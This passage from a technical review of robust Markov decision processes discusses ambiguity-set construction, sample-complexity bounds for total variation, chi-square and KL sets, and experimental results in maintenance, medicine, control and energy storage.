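That is a large error to allow after 40,000 samples. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per period, and in all 1,000 samples the process stayed there. With γ = 0.9, its estimated value is 10. If the ambiguity set allows the process to move to a worthless absorbing state with probability 0.0825 per period, the guarantee is only 5.74. A direct calculation for this row raises the guarantee to 9.43. If the true probability of leaving were 0.0067 or more, the chance of seeing no departure would be at most 0.05/40, so the planner can use 0.0067 as the limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit because it does not account for the low variance of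 rare events. Petrik and Russell suggest Bernstein's inequality, which does.

The factor 2^S also makes the radius grow with the number of states. With 100 states, the same 1,000 samples per pair give a radius of 0.396. Reducing it to 0.165 again takes about 5,750 samples per pair, or 2.3 million in total. For a fixed radius, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value, the bound has to cover only S events instead of 2^S, and the radius for the 10-state problem falls to 0.134.

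### Why joint coverage is too cautious

The formula covers all 40 rows at once, but a deterministic policy uses only one action in each state, so 30 of the rows do not affect its return. The planner can't leave those rows out, because the data also influence which policy it selects. The region also protects against errors in every direction, including those that would make the true return higher than estimated.

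For a single value function fixed before sampling, Hoeffding's inequality over the 40 rows bounds the shortfall at 0.058 times the function's range, compared with 0.0825 for the L1 region. The planner can't use the smaller bound directly because the function it needs, v, depends on the data.

Bayesian inference avoids this difficulty by treating the data as given, which fixes v, and the kernel as random. The kernel's posterior distribution combines the data with prior beliefs. Petrik and Russell first construct a credible set for each row. They draw many distributions from the posterior, centre a ball on the posterior mean and choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction β/(SA) of the draws. In the example this fraction is one in 800, so estimating the radius reliably takes many thousands of draws. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) extends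 the construction to weighted norms, in which errors on some next states count more than errors on others.

Their other method doesn't require each row's set to contain the true distribution with high probability. For a given value function, it chooses a threshold for each row so that the true expected next value is below the threshold with posterior probability at most β/(SA). The row's set is safe for that function if it contains at least one distribution whose expected value is at or below the threshold. The algorithm starts with a list of one value function, builds the smallest safe ball for each row and solves the robust MDP. If the balls aren't safe for the resulting value function, the algorithm adds that function to the list and builds new balls that are safe for the whole list. The loop may never end, in which case the planner can use credible sets for the rows that still fail the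 test.

In a single-row test with a 95 per cent target, the guarantee failed 5 per cent of the time with this method and never with the confidence regions or credible sets. No robust method failed in two complete MDPs, so even the tightest sets were larger than necessary. However, the Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior, and a confident but wrong prior can produce a set that is too small.

A planner who also expects the real world to differ from the simulator can add the two radii. If the real row is within 0.2 of the simulator's row, and the simulator's row is within 0.165 of the estimate, then by the triangle inequality the real row is within 0.365 of the estimate.

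### What a simulator has to provide

Theorems for a given radius σ usually assume a generative model, a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The planner draws N next states for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and solves the robust MDP with radius σ around it. The aim is to find a policy whose worst-case value over the ball of radius σ around the simulator's true probabilities is within ε of the best possible in every state.

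Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Finding an ε-optimal policy in an ordinary MDP takes about H³/ε² samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular method, while a lower bound is a number that any method needs. Lower-bound proofs usually construct two problems that are hard to tell apart from the data but have different good policies. If the bounds match, no method can improve on the rate.

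*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how robustness changes this rate for sa-rectangular balls. Earlier upper bounds for total variation and chi-square grew with the square of the number of states, as the L1 region does. The paper's bounds on the total number of samples grow only linearly. The proof uses a leave-one-out argument, which compares the computed values with values that do not depend on one part of the data, so it need not control every possible value function at once.

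### Total variation can need less data

For total variation, Shi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match, at

H² min(H, 1/σ) / ε² samples per pair.

When the radius σ is below 1/H, the robust problem has the same sample-complexity rate as the ordinary one. For larger radii, the rate is lower. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, for example, the robust problem needs about a tenth as many samples.

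The saving comes from a smaller range of values. From any state, nature can send the process to the worst state with probability σ. Let M and m be a policy's highest and lowest worst-case values. Since a period's reward is at most 1,

M ≤ 1 + γ[ σm + (1 − σ)M ].

Subtracting m from both sides and using m ≥ 0 gives M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the range M − m is at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. The total sampling error is of order H√((M − m)/N), so the number of samples needed is proportional to the range.

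The comparison holds for a fixed error ε, but an error of 1 is more serious on a range of 9 than on a range of 100. If both problems must reach the same error relative to these ranges, then by the same formulas the robust problem needs about ten times as much data as the ordinary one. Total variation robustness therefore requires no extra data only if the planner cares about absolute accuracy.

### Chi-square can need much more

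For chi-square balls, Shi and colleagues find that (1 + σ)H⁴/ε² samples per pair are enough. At a radius σ of about 1, the lower bound is also of order H⁴/ε², so with γ = 0.99 the robust problem can need about a hundred times as much data as the ordinary one. At many other radii, their lower and upper bounds differ by powers of H.

A small example shows why the shape of the ball matters. Suppose a state pays 1 per period, and the process leaves it for a worthless absorbing state with probability q. In a chi-square ball of radius 1, nature can raise q to q + √(q(1 − q)). A probability of 0.0001 then becomes about 0.0101, or roughly one failure per effective horizon when γ = 0.99. An ordinary planner can almost ignore such a rare failure, but the robust value depends heavily on its exact probability.

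| Problem, with γ = 0.99 | Value if q = 0.0001 | Value if q = 0.0002 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.16 | 0.01 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 30.9 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 8.7 |

Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of samples. With a total variation ambiguity set, the planner hardly needs to distinguish them, because the worst case adds 0.1 to the failure probability either way.

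### KL balls, with rates from 2026

Early upper bounds for KL balls contained a factor of e^H, which is e¹⁰⁰ for γ = 0.99. Later work replaced it with powers of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive nominal probability. Wang and colleagues (2026) tighten the upper bounds for KL sets and give lower bounds for every radius. They also quote sharper chi-square bounds than those above, with upper and lower bounds that match at radii of 1 or more. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

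| Ambiguity set | Enough samples per pair, times ε² | Necessary samples per pair, times ε² |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | H³ | H³ |
| Total variation | H² min(H, 1/σ) | H² min(H, 1/σ) |
| Chi-square | H³ + H⁴ max(σ, √σ) | H³ + H⁴σ |
| KL, 1/H ≤ σ < 1, p_min ≥ 1/H | H⁴√σ | H⁴σ |
| KL, 1 ≤ σ < log(1/p_min), p_min ≥ 1/H | H⁴e^σ | H⁴e^σ |

Suppose γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01. For a KL radius of 0.0001 or less, the robust problem needs no more data than the ordinary one. At a radius of 0.04, it needs between about 4 and 20 times as much, and no one has closed the gap between these lower and upper bounds.

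Rarer transitions make the problem harder. With p_min = 0.000001 and a radius of 1, any method needs at least about 10,000 times the ordinary amount of data, and the upper bound is 100 times higher than that. This is again because nature can greatly increase the probability of a rare transition, so the planner has to know the original probability accurately.

Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), about 4.6 for p_min = 0.01, the requirement drops to about 1/p_min samples per pair and no longer depends on ε. Only the worst possible path then matters, so the planner needs to know which next states are possible but not how likely they are. With 10 states and 4 actions, about 900 samples per pair are enough to see every possible next state at least once with 95 per cent confidence. Solving the worst-path problem then gives an exactly optimal policy, although an extremely cautious one.

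### Average reward

For the long-run average, H is infinite, so the rates above are useless and the span of the bias takes H's place. The bias of a state is the total extra reward from starting there, compared with earning the long-run average from the outset. The span is the largest difference in bias between two states. In the three-state example the span is 1, because G gives a reward of 1, B gives 0 and both lead back to the start. If sampling errors change the expected next bias by about span/√N in each period, the average reward changes by about the same amount. This suggests that N must be of order span²/ε².

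*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gave the first finite-sample guarantee for robust average-reward problems. It considers KL and related balls of small radius and assumes that the nominal process forgets its starting state at a uniform rate. The bound is t²/ε² samples per state-action pair, where t is the mixing time of the nominal process and ε is the target accuracy. One of the paper's two algorithms solves a discounted problem instead, and the other adds an anchoring state to stabilise the transitions.

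In 2026, Lu and colleagues replaced that assumption with weak communication, which lets some policies trap the process in one part of the state space as long as other policies can move it between all the states that matter in the long run. Their algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and doesn't take the span or p_min as input. It estimates the best robust average with about span²/(p_min ε²) samples per pair and finds a near-optimal policy with about span²/(p_min² ε²). The results cover sa- and s-rectangular sets with total variation, Wasserstein, KL and related balls.

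The wider scope comes with a larger policy bound, which contains a factor of 10,000 when p_min = 0.01. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 bound for total variation without this factor, (span + σ span²)/ε², but it requires stronger conditions on the process. They also list the earlier bound of Chen and colleagues with an additional factor of 1/p_min that the abstract of Chen's paper doesn't mention, so comparisons between these rates need care.

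### A fixed dataset

Shi and colleagues extend their upper bounds to datasets in which some state-action pairs are rarer than others, such as hospital records where some treatments are less common. They replace the number of pairs, SA, with 1/μ, where μ is the smallest share of the dataset that any pair receives. With 40 equally common pairs, 1/μ is 40 and the bound stays the same. If the rarest of the 40 makes up only 0.1 per cent of the records, 1/μ is 1,000 and the bound is 25 times as large. If a pair never appears, μ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

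A fixed radius gives no protection against such gaps. An action that happened to succeed in all three of its recorded uses looks excellent, and a KL or chi-square ball around that estimate contains only the estimate itself. Radii based on coverage adjust to the number of samples in each row. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, fewer than seven samples give an L1 radius above 2, the largest possible distance, so the ambiguity set contains every distribution over next states. The planner then avoids the action unless its worst outcome is acceptable.

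### Online interaction and states never visited

An online learner collects data by acting in the nominal environment and cannot sample from a state of its choice, which can make robust learning impossible. Suppose the starting state gives a reward of 1 per period and, in the nominal environment, the process never leaves it. Another state, U, gives no reward. One of U's two actions leads back to the start and the other stays in U, but which action does which is unknown to the learner.

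With γ = 0.9 and a total variation ball of radius 0.1, nature can send the process to U. The guarantee at the start is 9.10 if the policy takes the right action in U and 5.26 if it takes the wrong one. The learner never visits U, so it cannot discover the right action through interaction, whereas a single sample from a generative model would reveal it. A KL ball avoids the problem because it rules out the move to U. The guarantee is then 10 for either action, but it does not hold if the real environment can reach U.

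States that the process can reach but rarely does still require many samples, and the learner has to seek them out. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) does this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each state and action. The bonus keeps the estimate at or above the true robust value, so the learner tries actions it knows little about. This makes the method optimistic about sampling error, although it remains pessimistic about the environment. This version puts a KL penalty on nature's choice of transition probabilities, which likewise rules out states such as U. Its theorem bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best robust policy while learning.

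### Linear function approximation

With millions of states, sampling every state-action pair is impractical. A common remedy is the factor model described earlier, in which each pair's transition distribution is a mixture of r unknown distributions with known weights. The expected next value is then linear in the weights, and regression on observed transitions estimates its r coefficients. The amount of data needed therefore depends on r instead of the number of pairs.

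This linearity fails when the ambiguity set is a ball around each row. Suppose one factor always leads to a value of 0 and another to a value of 10. In a chi-square ball of radius 0.04, rows that use only one factor have worst-case values of 0 and 10. An equal mixture has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its worst-case value is 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4, whereas a linear fit through the single-factor rows would predict 5.

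Placing the ball around each factor restores linearity, because the worst-case value is then the weighted sum of the factors' worst-case values. For KL, the learner can estimate the mean of e^(−v(s′)/θ) under each factor by regressing it on the weights for several values of θ, and then choose the best θ for each factor separately. But this changes the ambiguity set. In the example, both factors are deterministic, so nature cannot distort them, and the mixture's worst-case value is 5 instead of 4.

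The data must also be varied enough. If two factors have equal weights in every observed pair, regression can estimate only their average. If the true rows are not mixtures of r factors, the resulting error remains no matter how many samples the learner collects.

### Why sampled robust updates are biased

Ordinary Q-learning updates its value for a state and action after each observed transition, without storing a model. A single sample is enough because the sampled next value is correct on average, but the same approach fails with a robust update.

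For the balls described earlier, the dual expresses the worst-case value as a maximum over dual variables, and for any fixed dual variables the expression being maximised is linear in the nominal probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with sample frequencies therefore leaves the expression correct on average. But taking the maximum tends to select dual variables for which the estimate is too high by chance, so on average the estimated worst-case value is at least the true one, and this bias makes the planner too optimistic.

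For rewards 0, 5 and 10 with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the KL ball of radius 0.0405 gave a score of 4.5. After one sample, the empirical distribution puts all its probability on one outcome, and the KL ball around it contains no other distribution, so the score is the observed reward. The average score is then 5.5, the ordinary mean, so a learner that used one sample per update would get no robustness. With two samples the average is 4.98, still above 4.5. The model-based methods above have the same bias, but it shrinks as N grows, and their error bounds already include it.

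One correction is to use a large batch of samples for every update. Another removes the bias completely by choosing the batch size at random. The learner first scores a single sample. It then draws a level k at random, takes 2^(k+1) new samples and computes

( score of the whole batch − average score of its two halves ) / ( probability of drawing k ).

Adding this to the first score gives an unbiased estimate. On average, level 0 contributes the change from one sample to two, here 4.98 − 5.5 = −0.52. Level 1 contributes the change from two to four, and so on, until the total reaches 4.5. High levels must be rare enough to keep the average batch small, but not so rare that dividing by their probability makes the estimate too variable.

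A third approach learns the dual variables along with the values. For fixed z and θ, the general dual contains only an ordinary expectation, so one sample gives an unbiased direction for improving them. The learner keeps a separate z and θ for every state and action and updates them faster than the values, so that they stay close to their best settings.

Some ambiguity sets need no bias correction. Suppose that, with probability 0.1, nature replaces the nominal transition row with an arbitrary distribution. The worst-case value is then 0.9 times the nominal mean plus 0.1 times the lowest next-state value. This is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a learner that knows the lowest value can form an unbiased estimate from one sample.

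Model-free methods have weaker guarantees so far. The upper bounds that Wang and colleagues list for KL balls range from H⁵/(p_min ε²) to H⁵/(p_min⁶ ε²) samples per pair. With p_min = 0.01 these differ by a factor of ten billion, which probably reflects differences in the proofs more than in the algorithms. Wang and colleagues expect that their analysis could be adapted to lower these bounds too.

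## Experiments and case studies: how robust policies perform

By construction, a robust policy has the best worst-case guarantee over its own ambiguity set. Experiments are needed to show how large the improvement is and how much return the planner gives up if the nominal model is right. They can also test the policy under kernels that are neither the nominal model nor the worst in the set, which a planner would usually expect in practice.

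### Replacing a machine

*Robust Markov Decision Process* compares factor sets with s-rectangular sets on two problems small enough to solve almost exactly. In the first, a machine passes through eight stages of wear, and in each period the planner either repairs it or does nothing. The machine earns 20 per period in the first seven stages and nothing in the eighth. A normal repair earns 18 and a long one earns 10. The discount factor is 0.8.

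Goyal and Grand-Clément fitted 12 factors to the 20 rows of the nominal kernel. They then let nature change each entry of the factors, or of the kernel in the s-rectangular case, by at most τ, and they also limited the total change. They scaled the returns so that the ordinary optimal policy has a return of 100 under the nominal model.

With the factor set, the robust policy was identical to the ordinary one at every τ tested. With the s-rectangular set, the robust policy was different and always randomised, but it improved the worst case only slightly. At τ = 0.05 it raised the worst case from 91.74 to 91.90 and lost 0.72 under the nominal model. At τ = 0.09 the worst case rose from 85.46 to 86.62, with a loss of 2.19 under the nominal model.

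The ordinary policy's worst case is less severe over the factor set than over the s-rectangular set (90.04 versus 85.46 at τ = 0.09). Goyal and Grand-Clément interpret this as evidence that factor sets are less conservative, but the two sets also differ in size. In the factor set, the absolute errors in each row can sum to at most 3.16τ. In the s-rectangular set, the errors in a state's two rows can together sum to at most 4.47τ, and if the policy always takes the same action, all of that error can fall in the row for that action. The rows the policy uses can therefore contain up to 1.41 times as much error as in the factor set. The ordinary policy's worst-case loss is 1.46 to 1.48 times as large over the s-rectangular set, so the difference in error limits could account for most of the gap. The coupling between states accounts for none of it, because a factor set and its rectangular hull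 give every stationary policy the same worst case when rewards have the form used here.

The two policies were also tested on 10,000 random kernels whose errors came from a few common factors and 10,000 whose errors were independent across entries. The ordinary policy had the higher average in both tests at every τ, so a planner facing this machine would have little reason to use a robust policy. With independent errors and τ = 0.09, for example, the ordinary policy averaged 97.55 and the s-rectangular policy 95.79.

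### Choosing a drug dose

The second problem has five health states and death, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose in each period. While the patient is alive, the rewards for these doses are 10, 8 and 6 respectively, because the model penalises invasive treatment. The discount factor is 0.95. The study takes the nominal kernel as given and tests the policies only in simulation.

The results for τ = 0.09 in both problems are as follows. A dash marks a combination for which the paper gives no result.

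| | Machine: ordinary and factor-robust | Machine: s-rectangular | Dose: ordinary | Dose: factor-robust | Dose: s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 100 | 97.81 | 100 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Worst case, factor set | 90.04 | – | 35.63 | 36.56 | – |
| Worst case, s-rectangular set | 85.46 | 86.62 | 31.51 | – | 38.69 |
| Average, errors from common factors | 99.86 | 97.69 | – | 91.26 | 87.26 |
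| Average, independent errors | 97.55 | 95.79 | – | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The ordinary policy loses about two thirds of its return in the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clément describe the deviations that cause this loss as small, but a change of a few percentage points is large for a probability of death. For a patient who would otherwise never die and earns the same reward in every period, adding τ to the probability of death per period divides the return by 1 + 19τ, which leaves 51, 43 and 37 per cent at τ = 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. The reported worst cases over the factor set are 50.26, 41.74 and 35.63. A change to one entry of the kernel can therefore explain nearly all of the loss. An ambiguity set that limited each error in proportion to the probability it affects would give a much milder worst case.

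At τ = 0.05, the factor-robust policy has the same nominal and worst-case returns as the ordinary policy, so the two are probably the same policy. At τ = 0.07, protecting against this loss raises the worst-case return by only 0.55 and lowers the nominal return by 7.08.

The s-rectangular policy gains more over its own set, 7.18 at τ = 0.09 for a nominal loss of 10.44. Part of this gain may arise because the doses share nature's budget. Raising the probability of death by τ in one row uses 2τ of the budget, since the same probability must come from other entries. The state's total budget is 4.24τ, enough to do this for two doses but not three, so randomising among all three limits the average increase. This benefit is credible only if the shared budget is, and there is no medical reason why a large error about one dose should leave less room for error about another.

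The paper does not report how either robust policy performs over the other's ambiguity set, and it gives no average for the ordinary policy on the dosing problem. The factor-robust policy's average on kernels with common factors fell from 98.66 at τ = 0.05 to 91.60 at τ = 0.07. Its nominal return fell by nearly the same amount, so the ordinary policy would probably still have averaged about 98. The results support the claim that the factor-robust policy does better on average than the s-rectangular one, but not the abstract's broader claim that robustness improves average performance.

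### How fast the exact algorithms run

Ho and colleagues tested speed rather than policy quality. They ran robust value iteration with s-rectangular sets on random MDPs with 10 to 100 states and on 15 standard problems, all with a discount factor of 0.99. Each run used one processor thread and stopped when the values changed by less than 0.00001. The baselines were three commercial solvers and, for 1-norm sets, the 2018 algorithm that follows the corners of a linear program.

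| Problem, 1-norm set | New algorithm (seconds) | 2018 algorithm (seconds) | Fastest commercial solver (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states and 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 |
| Random, 100 states and 100 actions | 104 | 4,241 | 16,941 |
| Inventory, 50 states | 5.10 | 2.56 | 108 |
| Blackjack | 77.8 | 30.4 | 1,062 |
| Taxi | 560 | 31.2 | 7,870 |

On the largest random problem, the new algorithm was 41 times as fast as the 2018 algorithm and 163 times as fast as the best commercial solver. However, the 2018 algorithm was faster on all 15 standard problems. Ho and colleagues describe it as competitive on small problems, but it was also 18 times as fast on Taxi, the standard problem that took the new algorithm longest. A problem's structure may matter as much as its size. In the random problems, each action can lead to 30 per cent of the states, whereas a move in Taxi has a single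 outcome under the nominal model. Trying both algorithms is worthwhile when transitions are sparse.

The choice of distance also affects the running time. The new KL algorithm took 5 times as long as the 1-norm algorithm on the largest random problem, but about 300 times as long (77 seconds instead of 0.26) on a capacity-planning problem with 50 states. These times are still practical. The commercial solver that could handle KL sets took 19 minutes on the same problem and failed on many of the larger problems.

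The comparison of the distances is only approximate, because the sets were not the same size. Ho and colleagues chose a KL radius of 0.005 to match a total variation radius of 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, every distribution in that KL ball is within 0.05 in total variation, but the converse does not hold. The KL problems therefore allowed a narrower range of distributions, and they also took longer to solve.

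Policy-gradient methods also require heavy computation, because each step needs a worst-case transition kernel. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derived that kernel in closed form for ambiguity sets that are norm balls. With S states and A actions, they put an update at about S²A operations, the same as for an ordinary policy gradient. General convex optimisation needs about S⁴A operations for sa-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ for s-rectangular ones. With 100 states, S⁴A is 10,000 times as large as S²A, ignoring constants. In their experiments, updates ran about a hundred times as fast as those of earlier robust methods.

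### Neural networks in simulated environments

A table of transition probabilities is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle, so researchers train neural networks in a physics simulator instead. In an early example, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a controller together with an adversary that pushed on the simulated body and received the negative of the controller's reward. When they changed the body's mass or the friction, the adversarially trained controllers performed better than those trained without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from solving a robust MDP because adversarial training seeks robustness to an opponent's behaviour without computing the optimal policy for a stated set of kernels.

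Changing the mass couples the transitions across states, because one number alters them all. A set of pushes is closer to rectangular, since the adversary can choose a different push in each state. If a motor applies force F to a block, making the block 20 per cent heavier has the same effect on its acceleration as an opposing push of F/6. An adversary that can push this hard in every state can therefore reproduce the effect of the heavier block, but it can also produce effects that no change of mass could.

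A test that varies only the mass therefore covers a small part of the ambiguity set. It can show that the policy handles a heavier body, but not that training against the rest of the set was necessary. One natural baseline is to train on several masses and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Another, called domain randomisation, is to draw a new mass at random for each training episode. If either baseline does as well as adversarial training, the larger set gave no benefit on that task.

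Robust fitted Q-iteration, the method Panaganti and colleagues proposed for offline data in 2022, is closer to the robust MDP. It trains a network towards robust Bellman updates with a total variation set and uses a second network for the dual variable. They also tested it by changing physical parameters of simulated control tasks after training, and reported that it held up better than non-robust methods.

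The total variation set alone does not explain such a result. Many standard simulators are deterministic, so the nominal model gives probability one to a single next state. A slightly heavier robot reaches a slightly different state, also with probability one, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes even a tiny change in mass, so the theorem that the true return is at least the worst-case value does not apply to the test. Any improvement must come from some other effect of the robust update.

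*Robust Gymnasium* by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) is a broader benchmark with more than 60 tasks, including robot control, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent problems. Users can disturb the agent's observations, actions or rewards, or the environment itself. Existing algorithms showed serious weaknesses in these tests. Only some of the disturbances fit the theory described so far. If a sensor reports the wrong position, for example, the agent no longer knows the true state. A larger ambiguity set for the transition probabilities does not solve that problem, because the robust Bellman equation still assumes that the policy can use the true state.

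### Is the gain due to the ambiguity set?

In a deterministic simulator, the effect of a total variation ball is easy to calculate. Suppose an action leads to a state with value v′, and let m be the lowest value of any state. With radius ε, nature moves probability ε to the worst state, so the worst-case value is

(1 − ε)v′ + εm.

The second term is the same for every action and state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the effective horizon falls from 100 periods to about 9. A planner choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten periods would wait at a discount factor of 0.99, because the later reward is worth 1.81. At 0.891, the later reward is worth only 0.63, so the planner would take the immediate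 one.

This applies to the unrestricted ball. A KL ball or a restricted total variation ball contains only the nominal outcome here, so the robust policy is the ordinary one, with no change in the discount factor. In practice, the network may treat nearby states as the same, which makes the outcomes appear random, so a trained policy may not match either calculation exactly.

The contamination set, in which an arbitrary distribution replaces the nominal one with probability ε, gives the same equivalence even when the simulator is random. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) use the resulting shorter horizon in their algorithm, which they tested on a car-racing task. If such a robust problem has no constraints, a user could get the same policy by lowering the discount factor in ordinary software. Comparing a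 contamination method with an ordinary learner at the original discount factor therefore cannot separate the benefit of robustness from that of a shorter horizon.

Constraints complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues maximise the worst-case reward while keeping other worst-case totals, such as a measure of safety, above given thresholds. The worst-case kernel can differ between totals, and they prove that greedy updates cannot solve the problem for general ambiguity sets. The learned solution may be a mixture of policies, with one drawn at the start of each episode, and its constraint values are averages over that draw. If the threshold is 10, an equal mixture of policies with worst-case values of 12 and 8 satisfies the constraint, although half of the episodes use a policy that violates it. An engineer who needs every episode to be safe has to check each policy separately.

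For other sets, robustness can take the form of regularisation, a penalty that a learner subtracts from its objective to discourage extreme solutions. Suppose nature can add an error δ to a row of the kernel, where the entries of δ sum to zero and its p-norm is at most β. If no probability becomes negative, the worst-case expected value is

nominal expected value − β × min over w of ‖v − w‖_q,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and w is a single number subtracted from every state's value. The last factor measures how widely the next-state values are spread. With values 0, 5 and 10, a nominal mean of 5.5 and a 1-norm radius of 0.2, the best w is 5 and the largest remaining difference is also 5. The penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which gives the familiar worst case of 4.5.

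Kumar and colleagues use this connection to avoid a separate optimisation over kernels. It also means that, for such sets, a robust method and a suitably regularised one are the same method. An experiment can still test whether this penalty works better than others, such as a reward for more random actions. A fair comparison would tune the strength of each penalty and the ordinary learner's discount factor with the same number of trials, in environments other than the test ones. Otherwise, a robust learner whose radius was tuned on the tested masses has an advantage over the ordinary learner.

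### Medical studies based on data

Ho and colleagues list applications of robust MDPs in medicine, hospital management, production planning, energy systems and choosing which products to stock. In a medical study, *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, Goh, Bayati and colleagues (2018) evaluated fecal immunochemical testing, a screening method for colorectal cancer. The data left many transition probabilities in their disease model imprecise, so they computed the highest and lowest discounted totals over an ambiguity set with separate constraints for each row of the transition matrix. They did not search for a new policy. Despite large uncertainty about the test's performance, they found it highly cost-effective relative to colonoscopy, the prevailing method.

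Rectangularity is less of a drawback in this kind of study. A conclusion that holds for every kernel in a rectangular set also holds for every coupled set inside it. The extra kernels widen the interval, so they can make the result inconclusive but cannot produce a false claim of robustness. However, this reasoning covers only the uncertainty that the set describes, and it does not correct for a disease model that leaves out an important state.

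*Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies*, by Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2023), optimises a policy for when a hospital should move a patient from the ward to intensive care, before an emergency forces the move. Under fairly general assumptions, both the ordinary and the robust policy transfer patients whose severity score exceeds a threshold. The robust policy has a lower threshold, so it transfers more patients. Using records from 21 hospitals in northern California, the study found that small changes in the parameters affected mortality, length of stay and the number of occupied intensive-care beds.

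In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton (2017) studied the order and timing of drugs that control blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Their ambiguity set combines an interval for each transition probability with a budget for the total deviation. A larger budget gives more protection in the worst case but lowers average performance. A planner can therefore set the budget to balance the two instead of assuming that every probability is at its worst limit.

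All three studies rely on models fitted to existing data, and none reports outcomes for patients treated under a robust policy. Hospital records show what happened to patients whom doctors transferred, but not what would have happened if those patients had been transferred earlier. If doctors moved the sickest patients first, the estimated effect of a transfer can be biased, however many records there are. An ambiguity set sized for sampling error does not account for this bias. A trial in which some wards followed the robust policy could measure the effect directly.

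### Uncertain control and energy storage

Bäuerle and Glauner apply their theory to a linear-quadratic control problem and to the management of renewable energy. Both applications use costs, which the planner minimises and nature maximises. In the control problem, the planner observes a deviation x from a target and applies a correction a. The next deviation is Ux + Va + W, where U, V and W are random. Nature chooses their distribution from a set in which W always has mean zero and is independent of U and V.

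Suppose one step remains, every cost weight is 1, U always equals 1, and V has mean 1 and variance σ². The best correction is −x/(2 + σ²). If σ² can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is 1, because more variance in V raises the expected cost of any correction. The robust planner therefore corrects a third of the deviation, while a planner who assumes V is always 1 corrects half.

| Variance of V | Cost with ordinary correction | Cost with robust correction |
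|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50x² | 1.56x² |
| 1 | 1.75x² | 1.67x² |

The table leaves out the cost of W, which is the same for both corrections. Uncertainty about the variance of W raises the worst-case cost but doesn't change the best correction. But under the exponential criterion, concern about additive noise made the planner correct more. The robust response can therefore be stronger or weaker, depending on which part of the model is uncertain. Robustness led to earlier intervention in the intensive-care study and leads to a smaller correction here.

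In energy storage, the equations for charging and discharging a battery may be well known even when the weather is not. Bäuerle and Glauner study models of this kind, with a fixed transition function and all the ambiguity in the distribution of the disturbances. They also give conditions under which nature always chooses the same distribution. Suppose that more wind never increases a storage operator's total cost, whatever the battery's charge. If one distribution in the set makes wind below any given threshold at least as likely as every other distribution does, nature always chooses it.

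For example, suppose wind output is 0, 5 or 10 units with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the ambiguity set is the earlier envelope for half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.4. The worst distribution in that envelope is (0.35, 0.5, 0.15), which lowers expected output from 5.5 units to 4. The same distribution is worst in every period and at every battery charge, so the operator can find the robust policy by solving an ordinary MDP with a more pessimistic wind forecast.

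The simplification fails if strong wind can also be costly, for instance because the operator has to pay to dispose of surplus power. The worst distribution may then depend on the battery's charge, with low wind being worst when the battery is empty and high wind when it is full. A single pessimistic forecast would miss one of these risks, so the operator would need the full robust calculation.
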